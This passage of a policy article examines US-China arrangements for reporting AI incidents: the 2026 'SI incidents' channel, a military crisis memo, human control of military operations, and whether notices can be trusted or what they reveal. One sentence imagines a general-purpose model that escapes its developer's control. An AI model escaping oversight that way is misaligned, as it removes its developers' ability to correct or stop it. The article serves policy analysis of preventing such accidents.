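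The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and has no provision for telling the other side about a failure. A general could overrule a false alarm from an AI warning system, as the two presidents wanted, and the other country might never hear of it.

The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Xiao (2026) called it "remarkable" in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to resume them in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

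Before Xi's visit to Washington that September, American officials wanted a "notification mechanism" for serious AI incidents, according to Dominican Republic Post's *What’s the US–China AI ‘hotline’ that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026). Both governments announced an agreement at the end of the visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their almost identical announcements. The American one promises "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term. The Chinese one uses "AI" instead.

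The choice of term could affect what counts as an incident. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described the channel as a way for either government to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its SI models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That wording fits a powerful general-purpose model that escapes its developer's control better than it fits a small image classifier that sends a drone the wrong way, though the drone may be more likely to start a fight.

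The two militaries may get their own channel. During the same visit, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to China's Foreign Ministry, whose one-page statement gave few details. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported both plans. The military channel would probably be better for an officer reporting a malfunctioning drone, provided it does not exclude accidents caused by software. AI accidents might go unreported if each channel's staff assumed that the other would handle them.

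In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead in AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

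Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it rests on one official's account in a television interview, and that account doesn't specify what makes an operation "major" or how much the human has to do. Udinmwen noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

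The table compares the reporting arrangements in the 1972 agreement, the proposal modeled on it and the new channel.

| | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Autonomous incidents agreement | US-China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1972 | Proposed in 2021 | Agreed in September 2026 |
| Trigger | A collision, damage or another incident between the two navies | A deployment in a disputed area, or a question about a system's behavior | A "serious incident", with no public definition |
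| Channel | Naval attachés and a yearly meeting | Military to military, possibly with a hotline | A direct government channel; no public information on who staffs it |
| Content of a notice | "Appropriate information" | Planned deployments and expected behavior | Not public |
| What stays secret | Whatever each navy considers inappropriate to share | The system's code | Not public |

EconoTimes points out that the public statements on the new channel also leave out what either government should do after receiving an alert. Officials may have settled this in private. Some secrecy about telephone numbers and codes would be normal, but there is less reason to hide the threshold for sending an alert. The 1971 agreement and the 2007 India-Pakistan agreement are both public, so other countries can judge from the texts whether an accident should have led to a notice.

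### Can a notice be believed?

A government that blames its software for an incident will find the claim hard to prove, because computer logs are easy to edit. Letting foreign experts examine the model might be the best proof, but it would give a rival the weapon's software.

Horowitz and Scharre respond that an agreement can regulate what a machine visibly does, without anyone inspecting its code. This works well for rules of conduct but only partly for accident notices, because a stray drone may behave exactly like one sent on purpose. The sender can help by including something in the notice that the other side can test immediately, such as a prediction of the drone's next turn or permission to shoot it down. A government that had sent the drone to spy or attack would be reluctant to give that permission.

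States can also send false notices. An article in Lawfare argues that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing, and easier still when there are no agreed rules for calling out the liar. The second point is a reason to write rules. If two countries have agreed to report accidents honestly, the victim of a false report can publicize it as a breach, and the liar will have trouble getting anyone to believe its next report, even if it is true.

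A Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023 shows how badly incident reporting between states can go without trust. China's Foreign Ministry said it was a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course. American officials called it a surveillance balloon, and a fighter shot it down on February 4. The Pentagon then asked for a call between the two defense ministers, and China declined. Some American officials later thought that the wind really had blown the balloon off course. If so, China told the truth about the accident, but its false statement about the balloon's purpose discredited its whole account.

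### What a notice gives away

Armed forces worry that admitting a failure will reveal a weakness an enemy could exploit. Proposals by Horowitz and Scharre for sharing safety tests raise a similar problem. If an American method helps China build more reliable military AI, it will reduce accidents but also improve China's weapons. Horowitz and Scharre suggest sharing how testing is organized while withholding technical details, and they leave governments to judge whether an enemy with dangerous, unreliable AI is worse than one whose AI works. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, similarly told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though distrust could still hinder it.

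An accident notice needs to include even less information, because it can leave out the cause. But a series of notices would reveal how often the system breaks down. Governments could limit this by requiring notices only when a machine crosses a border or comes within a set distance of foreign forces. A rival can often see such events for itself, so the notice reveals little more than that they were accidents. The drawback is that near misses deep inside a country's own territory would stay secret.

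The person who receives a warning also has to know what to do with it. According to an EconoTimes summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that Washington and Beijing lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. A technical fault could therefore still look like an attack. Chinese scholars have suggested agreeing on terminology and running joint exercises with imaginary AI accidents. An exercise can use an invented drone with an invented fault, so neither side has to reveal a real one, and the officers who would handle a real warning get some practice.
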